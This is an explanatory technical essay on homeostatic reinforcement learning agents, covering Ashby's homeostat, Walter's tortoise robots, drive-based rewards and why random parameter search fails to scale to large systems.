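# Homeostatic and survival-based reinforcement learning agents and their scaling limits

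## Agents whose goal is to keep internal variables within limits

A homeostatic agent is a program or robot that acts to keep internal quantities, such as stored energy, water or temperature, within the range it needs to keep working. The idea comes from physiology. In the nineteenth century Claude Bernard described how an animal's body holds its internal conditions roughly steady while its surroundings change, and in 1926 Walter Cannon named the process homeostasis. Around the middle of the twentieth century, W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that stabilised itself by trying random settings, and Grey Walter built small robots that explored a room and drove to a charging station when they needed to. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) traces the development from these machines to later robots that monitored their own motor temperature and battery level.

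Homeostatic agents are of practical interest for machines that have to run for a long time without supervision. A household robot must charge itself, avoid overheating, get worn parts replaced and also do the housework. These demands conflict because the robot has only one body.

### A simulated animal with two needs

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal that needs two abstract nutrients, which can stand in for energy and water. The level of each nutrient starts near 0 and falls by 0.00015 per step of a twentieth of a second, whatever the animal does. It rises by 0.1 when the animal reaches the right kind of food. The animal dies if either level drops below −1 or rises above +1. If it starts at 0 and eats nothing, it lasts about 6,700 steps, or five and a half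 minutes. To hold both levels steady, it has to find one item of each kind roughly every 33 seconds.

Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, used the term essential variables for internal quantities that must stay within limits for the agent to survive or keep working. He gave the example of blood pressure, since a fall in systolic pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 soon kills a man, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one is trivial. To find the essential variables of an unfamiliar species, he proposed starting animals off with one variable or another far from its usual value and watching whether the displacement fades or grows until the animal has turned into something very different. The variables whose displacements grow in this way are the essential ones. An observer can then check survival by checking that no essential variable leaves its limits.

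The viability zone is the set of internal states in which the agent counts as alive. In the example it is a square with energy along one side and water along the other, and the animal can die at any of the four edges, including the two it reaches by eating or drinking too much. The set point is the internal state designated as ideal, here the middle of the square.

Drive is a number that measures how far the internal state is from the set point. The term goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory of motivation dominated the field in the 1940s and 1950s. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) gave it a mathematical form in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. One simple choice is to square each deviation and add the squares. An animal whose energy is 0.6 below its set point and whose water is 0.2 below then has a drive of 0.36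 + 0.04 = 0.40. A meal that raises energy by 0.1 would lower the drive to 0.29, while a drink that raises water by 0.1 would lower it only to 0.37. Food is therefore more rewarding at this moment, but water would be more rewarding if the two deficits were swapped.

Di Paolo (2006), in the lecture slides *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, raised a problem with Ashby's definition of an essential variable by asking how such a variable can go out of bounds without causing death, and in what sense it is essential if it can. Ashby's own machine reorganised itself only after a variable had left its limits, which would be too late if leaving them were fatal. One workable answer is Yoshida's, which replaces the sharp boundary with a probability of surviving the next step that may become very small but never reaches zero. An animal can then enter a bad state and recover, though it risks dying while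 there.

### Why this is harder than a thermostat

The animal and its surroundings form a loop. By moving, the animal changes where it is and what it can reach. The surroundings change its body by supplying food or letting its reserves run down. The animal senses the new state of its body and compares it with the set point, and the result affects what it does next. Sensing one's own internal state is called interoception. Little of the four-legged animal's input is interoceptive. Of the 69 numbers that reach its controller at each step, 40 give distances to food, 27 describe posture and joints, and only 2 report nutrient levels. Real bodies supply many more internal signals. *The Coding Logic of Interoception* (2023), a review, lists mechanical, chemical and thermal signals from targets as varied as blood vessels, bone and body fluids.

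Laurencon and colleagues (2024) note in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning* that the internal state drifts if the agent does nothing, so the agent must act to keep it within limits.

So far this could describe a thermostat, which Ashby used as a standard example of a device that seeks a goal by correcting its errors. It increases the heating when the bath cools and decreases it when the bath is too warm. But the thermostat acts almost directly on the variable it measures, and it doesn't have to learn the connection because its designer has worked it out beforehand. Ashby listed six links in a gas thermostat, running from a capsule that swells with heat, through a lever and a gas tap, to the flame and back to the capsule. The designer has to arrange these links so that their combined effect opposes changes in temperature. Ashby estimated that parts put together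 at random would have an even chance of making a stable device.

The simulated animal's legs have no such link to its water level. Ashby illustrated the difference with two thirsty animals. A fish only has to swallow, while an antelope has to search, travel and find a way down to the river. He treated the two as ends of a continuous series, with the same principles throughout. That seems right about what counts as success, but it doesn't explain how the antelope acquires its behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin make the same complaint about later models of regulation, in which a deficit triggers a corrective response such as "go eat". Those models don't explain how that response becomes a strategy for an uncertain world.

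*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes the difficulty in terms of control theory. The agent tries to minimize a function that depends only on its internal state, but its actions mainly change the external state. They affect the internal state only by taking the agent to places with the right resources, and this effect is delayed. A ten-second walk to water takes the four-legged animal 200 decisions, each of which sets the torque at eight joints. Its internal water level falls at every decision until the last, so its internal readings don't show along the way whether the walk is leading to water.

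In living animals, digestion adds a further delay. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that taste bridges this delay by giving an early estimate of how the food will affect the body. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Animals that received the water by mouth quickly learned to peck the key, but animals that received the same amount through a tube into the stomach did not, although other tests showed that water by either route reduced thirst. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, that the signal that sustains food-seeking arises inside the body during digestion, and that earlier signals are proxies that help the animal learn and plan. The four-legged simulation has no digestive delay, since its food takes effect as soon as the animal reaches it.

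### Reinforcement learning, and where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with delayed consequences of this kind. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its senses and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a single number rating what has just happened. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In recent agents, the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters.

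An agent's observations are rarely complete. The four-legged animal detects food only within five metres, so two different situations can look the same to it. In general, a policy may therefore use the whole history of observations and actions, not only the latest observation.

The agent's aim is to make the discounted return as large as possible. This is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

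$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(t)$$

$R(t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each further step into the future. Small differences in $\gamma$ have large effects. For the four-legged animal, one meal makes up for about 670 steps of decline. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 670 steps ahead has about a thousandth of its full weight, so the meal after next hardly counts. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the same reward keeps about half its weight.

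The two broad ways to find a good policy are parameter search and gradient methods. Parameter search tries whole sets of parameters, either drawn at random or bred by a genetic algorithm, and keeps those that work. Ashby's machine uses a form of parameter search called ultrastability, in which a system changes its own parameters whenever an essential variable leaves its limits and stops when the variable is back inside. Gradient methods instead use experience to estimate which direction to change each parameter.

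In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what to reward, such as points in a game or distance walked. Suppose the designer of a simulated animal gives it one point per drink. The animal then has reason to drink whenever it safely can, thirsty or not, and to eat only when it would otherwise starve and be unable to keep drinking. Yoshida objects that nearly all earlier work on survival relied on hand-made rewards of this general kind, which do not guarantee survival behaviour, and expects the problem to grow when agents learn for days or months.

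The alternative is to compute the reward from the agent's internal state. Two versions are common in the literature. The drive-reduction reward is the drive before a step minus the drive after it, so a drink earns a positive reward when the animal is thirsty and a negative one when it has had enough. The survival-probability reward is the logarithm of the probability of surviving the next step. Training a neural network by reinforcement learning on a reward computed from internal state is called deep homeostatic reinforcement learning. The designer still chooses the variables and the set point, but doesn't have to specify a reward for each drink.

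Keramati and Gutkin argue that defining reward as drive reduction also removes a circularity from the study of animal behaviour, where animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek, because researchers can measure physiological stability independently. They also found that the drive-reduction reward needs the discount factor. Their analogy is an hour's walk over hills between two fixed points, with height standing for drive. If each descent is rewarded as much as an equal climb is penalized, regardless of timing, the total reward depends only on the heights at the two ends, and a route over the summit scores as well as one along the valley floor. Giving the near future more weight favours going down at once and staying down for as long as possible.

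### Acting before the deviation occurs

An animal that drinks only once it is thirsty may drink too late. Physiologists call regulation that acts before a deviation occurs allostasis. In *Predictive regulation and human design*, Sterling (2018) contrasts this with homeostasis, described there as correcting errors only after they occur, and argues that prediction is more efficient because it makes errors rarer and smaller. *Bridging physiology and psychology* (2026), a framework for teaching the subject, uses the engineering terms feedback for homeostasis and feedforward for allostasis.

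According to *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* (2019), critics of Sterling reply that Bernard and Cannon never claimed that the body holds its variables constant, and some doubt that allostasis adds anything to the older idea of homeostasis. Hardly anyone disputes that the body anticipates its needs, and many researchers now speak of reactive and predictive homeostasis.

Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment that provides evidence for anticipation. Animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and a distinctive cue came before each injection. Their temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had begun to compensate for the expected cooling.

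A learning agent can acquire this behaviour without a mechanism designed for it. When Keramati and Gutkin simulated the experiment, their agent learned to warm itself at the cue because doing so caused a small deviation from its set point but prevented a large one. Its set point never moved, whereas in the usual models of allostasis the expected demand shifts the set point. They also expect animals to learn deliberate preparation, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold, whereas allostatic theory, as they read it, allows only reflexes. In the running example, the animal would drink past its set point before crossing a dry stretch. "Homeostatic" therefore describes the agent's goal, which it may well pursue by planning ahead.

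### Five senses of scale

The question of whether these agents scale up has at least five parts, and a system can be large in one respect and tiny in the others. The four-legged animal is a reference point for each.

| Sense of scale | What grows | In the animal of Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Adjustable numbers in the policy | Roughly 35,000 |
| Number of needs | Essential variables to regulate together | 2 |
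| Richness of senses and body | Inputs and movable parts | 69 inputs, 8 joints, no camera |
| Length of life | Steps the agent can live through | At most 60,000, or 50 minutes |
| Variety of environments | Different worlds in which it must cope | One walled arena, ten items of each food |

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin mostly mean the third of these rows when they discuss the approach's scalability. Their examples range from simple lists of sensor readings to camera images, and from a few discrete actions to continuous control of joints, and the most advanced uses a physical robot. These are real advances, but an agent with camera input may still have only two needs and live in a single arena.

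Length of life also needs careful interpretation, because an agent may finish learning before the life being measured. The four-legged animal trained for up to 150 million steps, equivalent to 2,500 full lives. The researchers froze its parameters before testing it, so during the test it could respond to hunger but could not learn anything new about food.

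## Ashby's homeostat and its random search for stability

Ashby completed the homeostat in March 1948 in a laboratory at Barnwood House, a mental hospital near Gloucester where he was director of research. According to the British Library (2016), it was a bulky machine made of military surplus parts. Time's *Science* pages compared it to four storage batteries set in a square, with a small magnet swinging over each, and reported that Ashby thought it the closest thing yet to a synthetic human brain. That claim rested on the machine's ability to find other wiring that brought the magnets back to the middle when its current wiring made them swing out of control. It could change its own parameters at any time while it ran, with no separate training period.

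### Four magnets and a stepping switch

Each of the four boxes, or units, turns the angle of its magnet into an electric current. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage on the wire depends on where the magnet points. A valve amplifier converts this voltage into a current, which is zero when the magnet is central and grows in proportion to how far the magnet turns to either side. The current flows to the other three units and back to the unit that produced it.

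Each incoming current passes through two controls before it reaches the coil that pushes the magnet. A potentiometer sets what fraction of the current gets through, and a commutator sets its direction. Together they act as a weight between −1 and +1. If unit 1 applies a weight of +0.5 to unit 2's current, half of that current gets through and pushes magnet 1 towards the side that magnet 2 is on. With a weight of −0.5, the current pushes equally hard the other way. The four units have four inputs each, so there are sixteen weights.

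The operator could set any weight by hand or leave it to a stepping switch. Each unit had one such switch, with 25 positions that Ashby filled with values from a printed table of random numbers. The four switches together gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. A unit's switch stayed still until the unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, where the current became strong enough to close a relay. The switch then moved one position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The search was effectively random because, although the machine stepped through a fixed list, the next setting didn't depend on how the last one had failed.

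The deflections of the magnets are the machine's essential variables. Ashby intended 45 degrees to trigger the search, not to represent death. In *Design for a Brain* he argues that an organism's trigger points must lie between the normal value of an essential variable and the extreme that would kill. This partly answers Di Paolo's objection, since an organism can survive a variable crossing its trigger point. The search must then succeed before the variable reaches the lethal extreme.

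### The equation and the two feedback loops

Ashby's equation for the motion of a magnet, in the compact form that Battle (2015), in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, gives for $n$ units, is

$$\frac{d^2x_i}{dt^2} = h\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_{ik}\,x_k \;-\; j\,\frac{dx_i}{dt}$$

Here $x_i$ is the angle of magnet $i$, and $a_{ik}$ is the weight in unit $i$ on the current from unit $k$. The constant $h$ sets how strongly the coils push, and $j$ sets the drag of the water on the moving parts. Each magnet's acceleration is a weighted sum of all the magnets' angles, including its own, minus a drag that grows with its speed.

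The equation contains no spring. Nothing pulls a magnet towards the centre except the currents, so whether it stays there depends on the weights. The drag matters too, because without it the magnets could at best swing back and forth for ever. When drag is strong enough to swamp the magnet's inertia, the equation simplifies, after a change in the unit of time, to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_{ik}\,x_k$$

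With the weights fixed, this equation determines the path that the magnets will follow from any starting position. Ashby calls the whole collection of such paths a field. Changing a weight replaces one field with another. An ultrastable system, as he defines it, changes its field whenever the path it is following reaches a state at which its parameters change, and keeps the first field whose path does not. In the homeostat those states are the ones with a magnet at about 45 degrees or beyond. The aim is purely negative, since any weights will do as long as no magnet goes too far. (Yoshida later recast this aim as making survival as probable as possible.)

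A later edition of Ashby's book, quoted in Williams's *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks* (2006), describes the same idea as two feedback loops. The first runs continuously between an organism and its surroundings, and is the only one a thermostat has. The second is slower. It runs from the surroundings through the essential variables to the organism's parameters, and acts only when one of those variables leaves its limits.

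An experimenter can treat one unit of the homeostat as the organism and the rest as its surroundings, although the machine has no outside world. The magnets and their currents then form the fast loop, and the relays and stepping switches form the slow one.

### Two units with numbers

Take two units and use the simplified equation. Suppose that each unit feeds its own current back with a fixed weight of −0.5, which on its own would bring the magnet to rest at the centre. Unit 2 gives unit 1's current a weight of 0.4, also fixed. Unit 1's stepping switch controls the remaining weight, which starts at 0.9:

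$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -0.5\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2 \qquad\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = 0.4\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$$

Suppose the operator pushes magnet 1 to 15 degrees and magnet 2 to 10. Magnet 1 then moves at −7.5 + 9 = 1.5 degrees per unit of time, and magnet 2 at 6 − 5 = 1 degree. Both move outwards because the push each receives from the other is stronger than the pull of its own feedback towards the centre. Their speeds increase in proportion to their deflections. After about 11 units of time, magnet 1 reaches 45 degrees and magnet 2 reaches 30.

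The relay in unit 1 closes and its switch moves to the next position. Suppose this position gives a weight of −0.7. Magnet 1 now moves back towards the centre at −22.5 − 21 = −43.5 degrees per unit of time. It overshoots by about 9 degrees and returns. Ten units of time after the change, both magnets are within half a degree of the centre. The relay has opened again, so the switch stays where it is and the weight remains −0.7.

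If the switch had landed on 0.8, magnet 1 would have kept moving outwards and the switch would have moved again. With both self-weights negative, the pair is stable if the product of the self-weights, here 0.25, is greater than the product of the cross-weights. The cross-weight product was 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 before the switch moved, which was too large, and −0.7 × 0.4 = −0.28 afterwards. Any setting below 0.625 would have made the pair stable. If the settings are spread evenly between −1 and +1, about four in five meet this condition, so the search should be short for two units, but it becomes much longer as the number of units grows.

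The machine's actual test is cruder than this inequality because it depends on where the magnets happen to be. In one of Ashby's examples, a system tries four fields. The third contains a stable resting point, but the path from the system's current position leads out of bounds, so the system discards that field. Conversely, a field can survive because the magnets happen to lie on the one path that leads to rest, even though almost any knock would send them out of bounds. Ashby shows that repeated random disturbances tend to remove such fragile solutions, because a knock that pushes a magnet past its limit starts a new search. A homeostat that nobody disturbs may therefore keep a poor solution indefinitely.

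### Recovery from a push or a change of wiring

The simplest demonstration in *Design for a Brain* uses a single unit that feeds back into itself. Ashby pushed the magnet aside and it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection between output and input, so the feedback drove the magnet outwards. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection a second time, three settings failed before a fourth brought the magnet back.

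With two units, Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and let the switch set the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. When he reversed the first effect, the pair became unstable, and the machine restored stability by reversing the second effect. Ashby compares this to a rat that has learned to find food down the right fork of a maze and then has to learn to turn left. He also contrasts the machine with an ordinary automatic pilot, which, if connected to an aircraft's ailerons the wrong way round, makes every roll worse until the aircraft is lost. An ultrastable automatic pilot would make the roll worse only until the roll became large enough to start changing the pilot's connections.

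Ashby also joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. Three connected units became unstable, searched for new weights, and settled again. When he removed the fibre, they became unstable once more, because the new weights worked only with the fibre in place. The search had adapted the machine to a constraint absent from its design, which is probably the best argument for building a machine this way.

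In another run, Ashby acted as an animal trainer. Whenever he moved magnet 1 and magnet 2 moved in the same direction, he punished the machine by forcing magnet 3 past its limit. After two punishments, magnet 2 moved the opposite way, and it did so again in later tests. The machine had no representation of the rule, but each punishment changed its weights, which stayed in place once they made magnet 2 move the opposite way.

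Ashby presents these as individual tracings, mostly from one to three units. They show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often it works or how long it usually takes.

### No memory and no partial success

Ashby himself lists the machine's weaknesses. The homeostat's only memory is its present setting, so adapting to a second environment usually overwrites its adaptation to the first. When it returns to the first environment, it has to search from the beginning and is no quicker than before. By contrast, he remarks, a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two.

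Ashby partly got round this by reversing one of the connections from time to time, so that the machine faced two environments in turn. A setting that suited only one of them failed at the next reversal, so the machine kept changing settings until it found one that suited both. But this requires a single set of weights that works in every environment, and such sets become rare as the number of environments rises.

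The other great weakness is that failure carries almost no information. In the one-unit run, three settings failed completely and the fourth succeeded completely, with no improvement along the way. A magnet at 45 degrees shows that the present weights don't work, but not which weight is at fault or whether a small change would have been enough. Gradient methods depend on this information. Ashby's own definition of trial and error requires only that each new trial differ from the last, not that it be better.

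The timing of the switch also causes trouble. If it moves too soon, a good setting has no time to bring the magnet back, and if it waits too long, a bad setting can do serious damage. The method fails completely against sudden dangers. Ashby imagines a relay that releases a powerful spring when the magnets reach some arbitrary position. The homeostat would drift into that position without warning, because its essential variables would look normal until the spring was released.

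Ashby argues that such failures support the homeostat as a model of the brain, because animals fail in similar ways. A stalking cat, for example, relies on its prey seeing a peaceful scene until the last moment. This defence is reasonable given his stated aim of copying the brain, but it is of little use to an engineer who needs a robot to keep working.

In Williams's software version of the homeostat, each simulated unit used a curve made of straight segments to turn the sum of its inputs into an output, which it had to keep within a target range. When the search could change only the connections between units, some units never succeeded. No input could make their fixed curves produce an acceptable output, so changing the connections could not help. When the search could change the curves instead, four-unit networks almost always settled within about 30 time steps.

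The second difficulty is that keeping every internal variable steady can prevent a network from responding to its surroundings. Williams required one unit to give a low output for one external signal and a high output for another, while the other units stayed within a narrow range. The network could do this when every unit received the signal directly. This became extremely difficult when the signal reached the output unit only through the others, because those units had settled into holding their own outputs steady and so blocked the signal.

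### A homeostat on wheels

Ashby suggested that a mobile homeostat could seek light if its limits were set so that dim places triggered the search. In *Ashby's Mobile Homeostat*, Battle (2014) simulated such a robot with two units and let users swap its "eyes" to see whether it would adapt again. Battle then built a physical version with two driven wheels, one for each unit. The units had no direct connection, so each could affect the other only by moving the robot and changing what its sensors received.

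Four photocells around the body supplied the inputs. The robot used their readings to calculate the direction of a single lamp and the overall brightness, which was its main essential variable. The motor outputs were also essential variables, to keep the motors from sticking at full speed. Every three seconds the robot checked whether any essential variable was out of bounds and, if so, switched to new random weights. Battle counted a set of weights as stable if it lasted a minute, or twenty checks.

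The robot found many stable solutions, and in many of them it spun on the spot. Spinning keeps the brightness constant, so it passes the test. Battle was more interested in a solution that made the robot circle the lamp in reverse, once every 6.7 seconds. In half a minute of recorded data, the brightness never fell below 0.1, which would have triggered a new search. The search set only four weights for this behaviour, at 0.10, −0.72, 0.34 and 0.10. Battle had fixed the others beforehand.

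The experiment confirms that Ashby's scheme can control a real robot, with motors and sensors that differ from those in the simulation. But if the robot strayed too far from the lamp, a separate routine returned it to a chosen distance and direction before the next attempt, and if it hit the lamp, another routine backed it away. An animal that wanders away from its food has no such help. Battle also does not report how many sets of weights the robot tried before it found the orbit, so it is hard to judge how efficient the search was.

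### Walter's tortoises

Light-seeking robots already existed in Ashby's time, and they needed no search. Grey Walter built two, Elmer and Elsie, around 1948. He called them tortoises and described their construction in *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (1953). Carnegie Mellon's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* lists simple parts, with a light-sensitive tube for an eye and two valve amplifiers driving relays for the steering and drive motors.

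Cal State Long Beach's *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots* explains how the circuit produced the behaviour. Normally the steering motor turned slowly while the drive motor ran at half speed, so the tortoise moved in arcs and its eye swept the room. When the eye detected a bright enough light, the steering stopped and the tortoise headed towards it. If the light became too bright, the steering started again and the tortoise turned away. When its shell struck an obstacle, the circuit switched back and forth until the tortoise worked itself free.

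The same circuit controlled recharging. The charger stood in a brightly lit hutch, and the brightness at which the tortoise turned away depended on its battery charge. A fully charged tortoise therefore approached the hutch and then turned away, while one with a low battery drove inside.

In that respect a tortoise did more for its own survival than Ashby's machine, which had no energy supply to maintain. But Walter had worked out every connection in advance, as the designer of a thermostat does. If someone had rewired a tortoise to steer away from the hutch when its battery was low, it would have kept doing so until the battery ran out.

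## Why searching for parameters did not scale

The homeostat could recover from rewiring that would have left one of Walter's tortoises stranded, but it had only four units. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby asks whether a homeostat of a hundred units could adapt, then considers the human brain, with its roughly ten billion nerve cells. If people had to find by chance a single setting that produced all their adult behaviour, he writes, "we would wait for ever". Infants don't take forever to develop that behaviour, so something about the homeostat's method must be wrong for large systems.

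### The cost of redrawing everything

The homeostat's four switches gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ten such switches would give 25¹⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A machine that tried one combination every two and a half seconds would take eleven days to try them all with four switches and more than seven million years with ten.

A random search can stop at the first stable combination, though, without trying the whole list. If a fraction $p$ of the combinations are stable and the redraws are independent, the search takes $1/p$ redraws on average. When one combination in a hundred is stable, that average is a hundred redraws, whether the list has thousands of entries or trillions. So the size of the list matters less than how fast the stable fraction shrinks as the system grows.

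Ashby shows how much this depends on whether the system can keep a partial success. He imagines 1,000 parts, each with an even chance of coming right in any one second. If all 1,000 must come right in the same second, the chance is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the average wait is about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If the parts settle one after another, each takes two seconds on average and the whole takes 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. If they all try at once and each keeps its own success, about half of the unsettled parts settle every second, and the job takes about eleven seconds. (Ashby's printed times for the two quicker routes, eight minutes and half a second, are slips in the arithmetic. They hardly matter next to 10²⁹¹ centuries.)

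Search time grows in the same way when one setting has to suit several environments. Ashby supposes that a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and that the machine takes a second on average to find a setting that suits one environment. Finding a setting that suits three then takes 100 seconds, and finding one that suits twenty takes about three billion centuries, which is too long for a faster machine to make the search practical.

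### Stable systems become rare as they grow

These examples assume that each part has fixed odds of success. In a homeostat the odds depend on how the units affect one another, so they have to be measured. Ashby began by hand, filling square grids of weights from a table of random numbers and testing each grid for stability. The labour grew roughly as the fifth power of the number of variables, so he soon had to stop. He concluded that one should assume a large random system is unstable unless there is evidence that it is stable.

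Gardner (1968) did the same by computer in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, working under Ashby's guidance at the University of Illinois. The systems followed the simplified homeostat equation. Gardner set every self-weight between −1 and −0.1, so that each variable alone would return to rest. The weights between different variables ran from −1 to +1. The results below are for systems in which every variable affected every other.

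| Variables | Systems tested | Share stable | Redraws needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 152 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 49 | 33% | 3 |
| 5 | 36 | 25% | 4 |
| 6 | 54 | 6% | 18 |

The figure for two variables is easy to check. Half of the time the two cross-weights have opposite signs, and the pair is always stable. When they have the same sign, the pair is stable if the product of the self-weights exceeds the product of the cross-weights, which happens in about half of those cases, so about three quarters of all pairs are stable. The figure for six variables is much rougher because it comes from three stable systems out of 54.

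Larger systems have more ways to fail because instability can arise from a loop that runs through several variables. Ashby gives an example of three variables that are stable alone and in every pair but unstable together. Testing each part and each pair therefore doesn't establish that the whole system will work.

Over this range, each added variable roughly halves the share of systems that are stable. *On the synthesis of general systems* (Weintraub and Makridakis, 1971) extended Ashby's work analytically and found that, in linear systems, the probability of stability falls exponentially with the number of variables. If Gardner's rate of decline continued, a random search would need more than 10²⁷ redraws to stabilise a hundred variables.

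The chance that a system is stable rises abruptly as connections are removed. A system of ten variables has 90 possible connections between different variables. Gardner found that almost no such system was stable until about 85% of the connections were missing, and that almost all were stable beyond that point. The computer took over a minute to test each ten-variable system, so the samples near the threshold were small, but smaller systems showed the same trend towards a sharp change. Gardner and Ashby published this result in 1970.

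For large random systems, the threshold has a simple form. If every variable returns to rest at the same rate when left alone, and the unit of time makes that rate 1, the system is almost certainly stable when

$$\sigma < \frac{1}{\sqrt{nC}}$$

and almost certainly unstable when $\sigma$ is larger than this. Here $n$ is the number of variables, $C$ is the share of possible connections that are present, and $\sigma$ is the typical strength of a connection (the root mean square of the weights). The product $nC$ is roughly the number of connections that reach each variable. With weights like Gardner's, the formula allows about 0.9 connections per variable. Gardner's ten-variable systems changed over at about 1.2, which is close for a formula meant for large $n$.

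A system of 1,000 variables can therefore be stable with about one strong connection per variable, or with every variable connected to every other if each connection is only about 3% as strong as a variable's own tendency to return to rest. A randomly drawn system with many strong connections per variable will almost never be stable.

This result applies to linear systems with random weights. Large stable systems exist, including brains, but finding one by random redrawing means hitting on it among all the others. An agent also needs more than stability, because a robot that stands still until its battery runs out may be stable in Gardner's sense.

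### Blind search or tight coupling?

There are two explanations of the failure, and they suggest different remedies. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, argues that the homeostat was in principle a general-purpose learning machine, but nobody could scale it up because it searched for its parameters at random. Ashby came to think that most of the difficulty came from his assumption, made for convenience, that every variable affected every other at all times.

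The simulated homeostats in Williams offer some evidence on the question because they kept the random search while varying other things. Every unit received input from all the units, and both weights and outputs ranged from 0 to 1. At each time step, any unit outside its target range randomly chose either new incoming weights or a new curve, while units inside the range kept theirs.

Williams ran 1,000 networks of each type and recorded the share of units and the share of whole networks that were within range at each step. Williams used these measures instead of the average time to success because networks that never succeed have no such time. The networks that searched for weights had 4, 10 or 20 units, and those that searched for curves had 4, 10 or 50. In separate runs with four units, Williams widened the target range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.3–0.7 and then to 0.2–0.8.

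Larger networks were less likely to have every unit within range at a given time, whichever search they used. The width of the range mattered more than the number of units. With a wide range, a unit can tolerate more disturbance from its neighbours, and more of the random settings are good enough.

The networks that redrew their curves needed far fewer steps than would be expected of a fully connected system. About 30 steps were nearly always enough for four units, and were also enough for larger networks of up to 50 units. A random curve has at least a one in five chance of turning a given input into an output between 0.4 and 0.6. At those odds, if 50 units had to succeed in the same step, the average wait would be 5⁵⁰, or about 10³⁵, steps. If each unit succeeded independently and then stayed successful, the average wait for all 50 would be about 21 steps. Williams's networks evidently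 behaved much more like the independent case, although every unit was connected to every other.

The large networks settled because the connections between units had little effect. In a 50-unit network, a unit's input can range from 0 to 50, and a change in one neighbour moves it by at most 1, a fiftieth of the width of the curve. Most such changes leave the unit within its range. Single units did slightly better in large networks than in small ones. A completely blind search can therefore settle a fairly large system, provided the units disturb one another very little, which supports Ashby's explanation.

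However, this support comes from a very easy task, in which the units only had to hold their outputs steady. When Williams tried to make a network carry a signal from one unit to another, the same insensitivity got in the way. An agent that has to walk to water needs what it sees to affect how it moves its legs. Making the parts independent shortens the search by removing some of the coordination that the search was meant to find.

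Ashby saw this difficulty and illustrated it with a learner driver who can just about keep the car on the road, but steers towards the pavement when trying to change gear. A skilled driver can change gear without affecting the steering, but must sometimes coordinate the two, as at a sharp corner. Ashby proposed a system whose variables stay constant much of the time, so that parts of it become independent for a while and then rejoin. In Ashby (1956), *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, he recorded what he considered a better proof than the one in his book that learning parts have to be separate.

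There is some evidence that animals can learn separately in different parts of the body. In an experiment cited by Ashby, Parker fed sea anemones pieces of meat and pieces of filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of the mouth. After eight or ten trials, the tentacles on that side accepted the meat and discarded the paper. When Parker moved the experiment to the other side, the anemone swallowed the paper again until that side had learned too. Because the two sides were separate, the first side kept what it had learned, and the second side got no benefit from it.

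Separate parts also need separate tests. In Ashby's 1,000-part example, each part somehow detects when it is right and stops changing. A homeostat unit can do this because its own magnet is an essential variable. The four-legged animal has roughly 35,000 parameters but only two nutrient levels, and if it starves, those levels don't show which parameters were at fault. The explanations for the failure to scale therefore overlap, because blind search can work when each part has its own signal of success, but an agent with a body rarely has that many signals.

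Williams describes a robot by Di Paolo that shows the problem on a small scale. The robot's essential variable was its battery charge, which rose when it approached lights. Piecewise-linear curves like those in the simulated homeostat converted its sensor readings into motor commands, and the curves began to change whenever the charge fell below a threshold. The robot learned to approach lights reliably, and it adapted when Di Paolo swapped its sensors, even repeatedly. But this could take a very long time, with no guaranteed limit, and the robot did not necessarily keep what it had found. Williams concluded that such ideas would probably need a more directed search to work on anything beyond trivial problems.

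### A genetic algorithm replaces pass or fail with a score

By the 1990s roboticists could search for parameters with a genetic algorithm, which scores each controller it tries. A controller that half works is more likely to pass on its parameters than one that doesn't work at all.

The algorithm begins with a population of random controllers, each encoded as a string of numbers called a genotype. It builds every controller, runs it on the task and gives it a fitness score. It then chooses parents for the next generation, favouring those with high scores. In one scheme Williams describes, the algorithm picks parents by spinning a roulette wheel on which the best of $N$ controllers has $N$ slots, the next best $N-1$, and so on down to one. With a population of 100, each spin has about a 2% chance of picking the best controller and about a 0.02% chance of picking the worst.

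To make a child, the algorithm may use crossover, copying one parent's numbers up to a random point and the other parent's numbers after it. It then mutates the child by making small random changes to some or all of its numbers. When there are enough children, they replace the old population, and the cycle repeats until a controller is good enough or the generation limit is reached.

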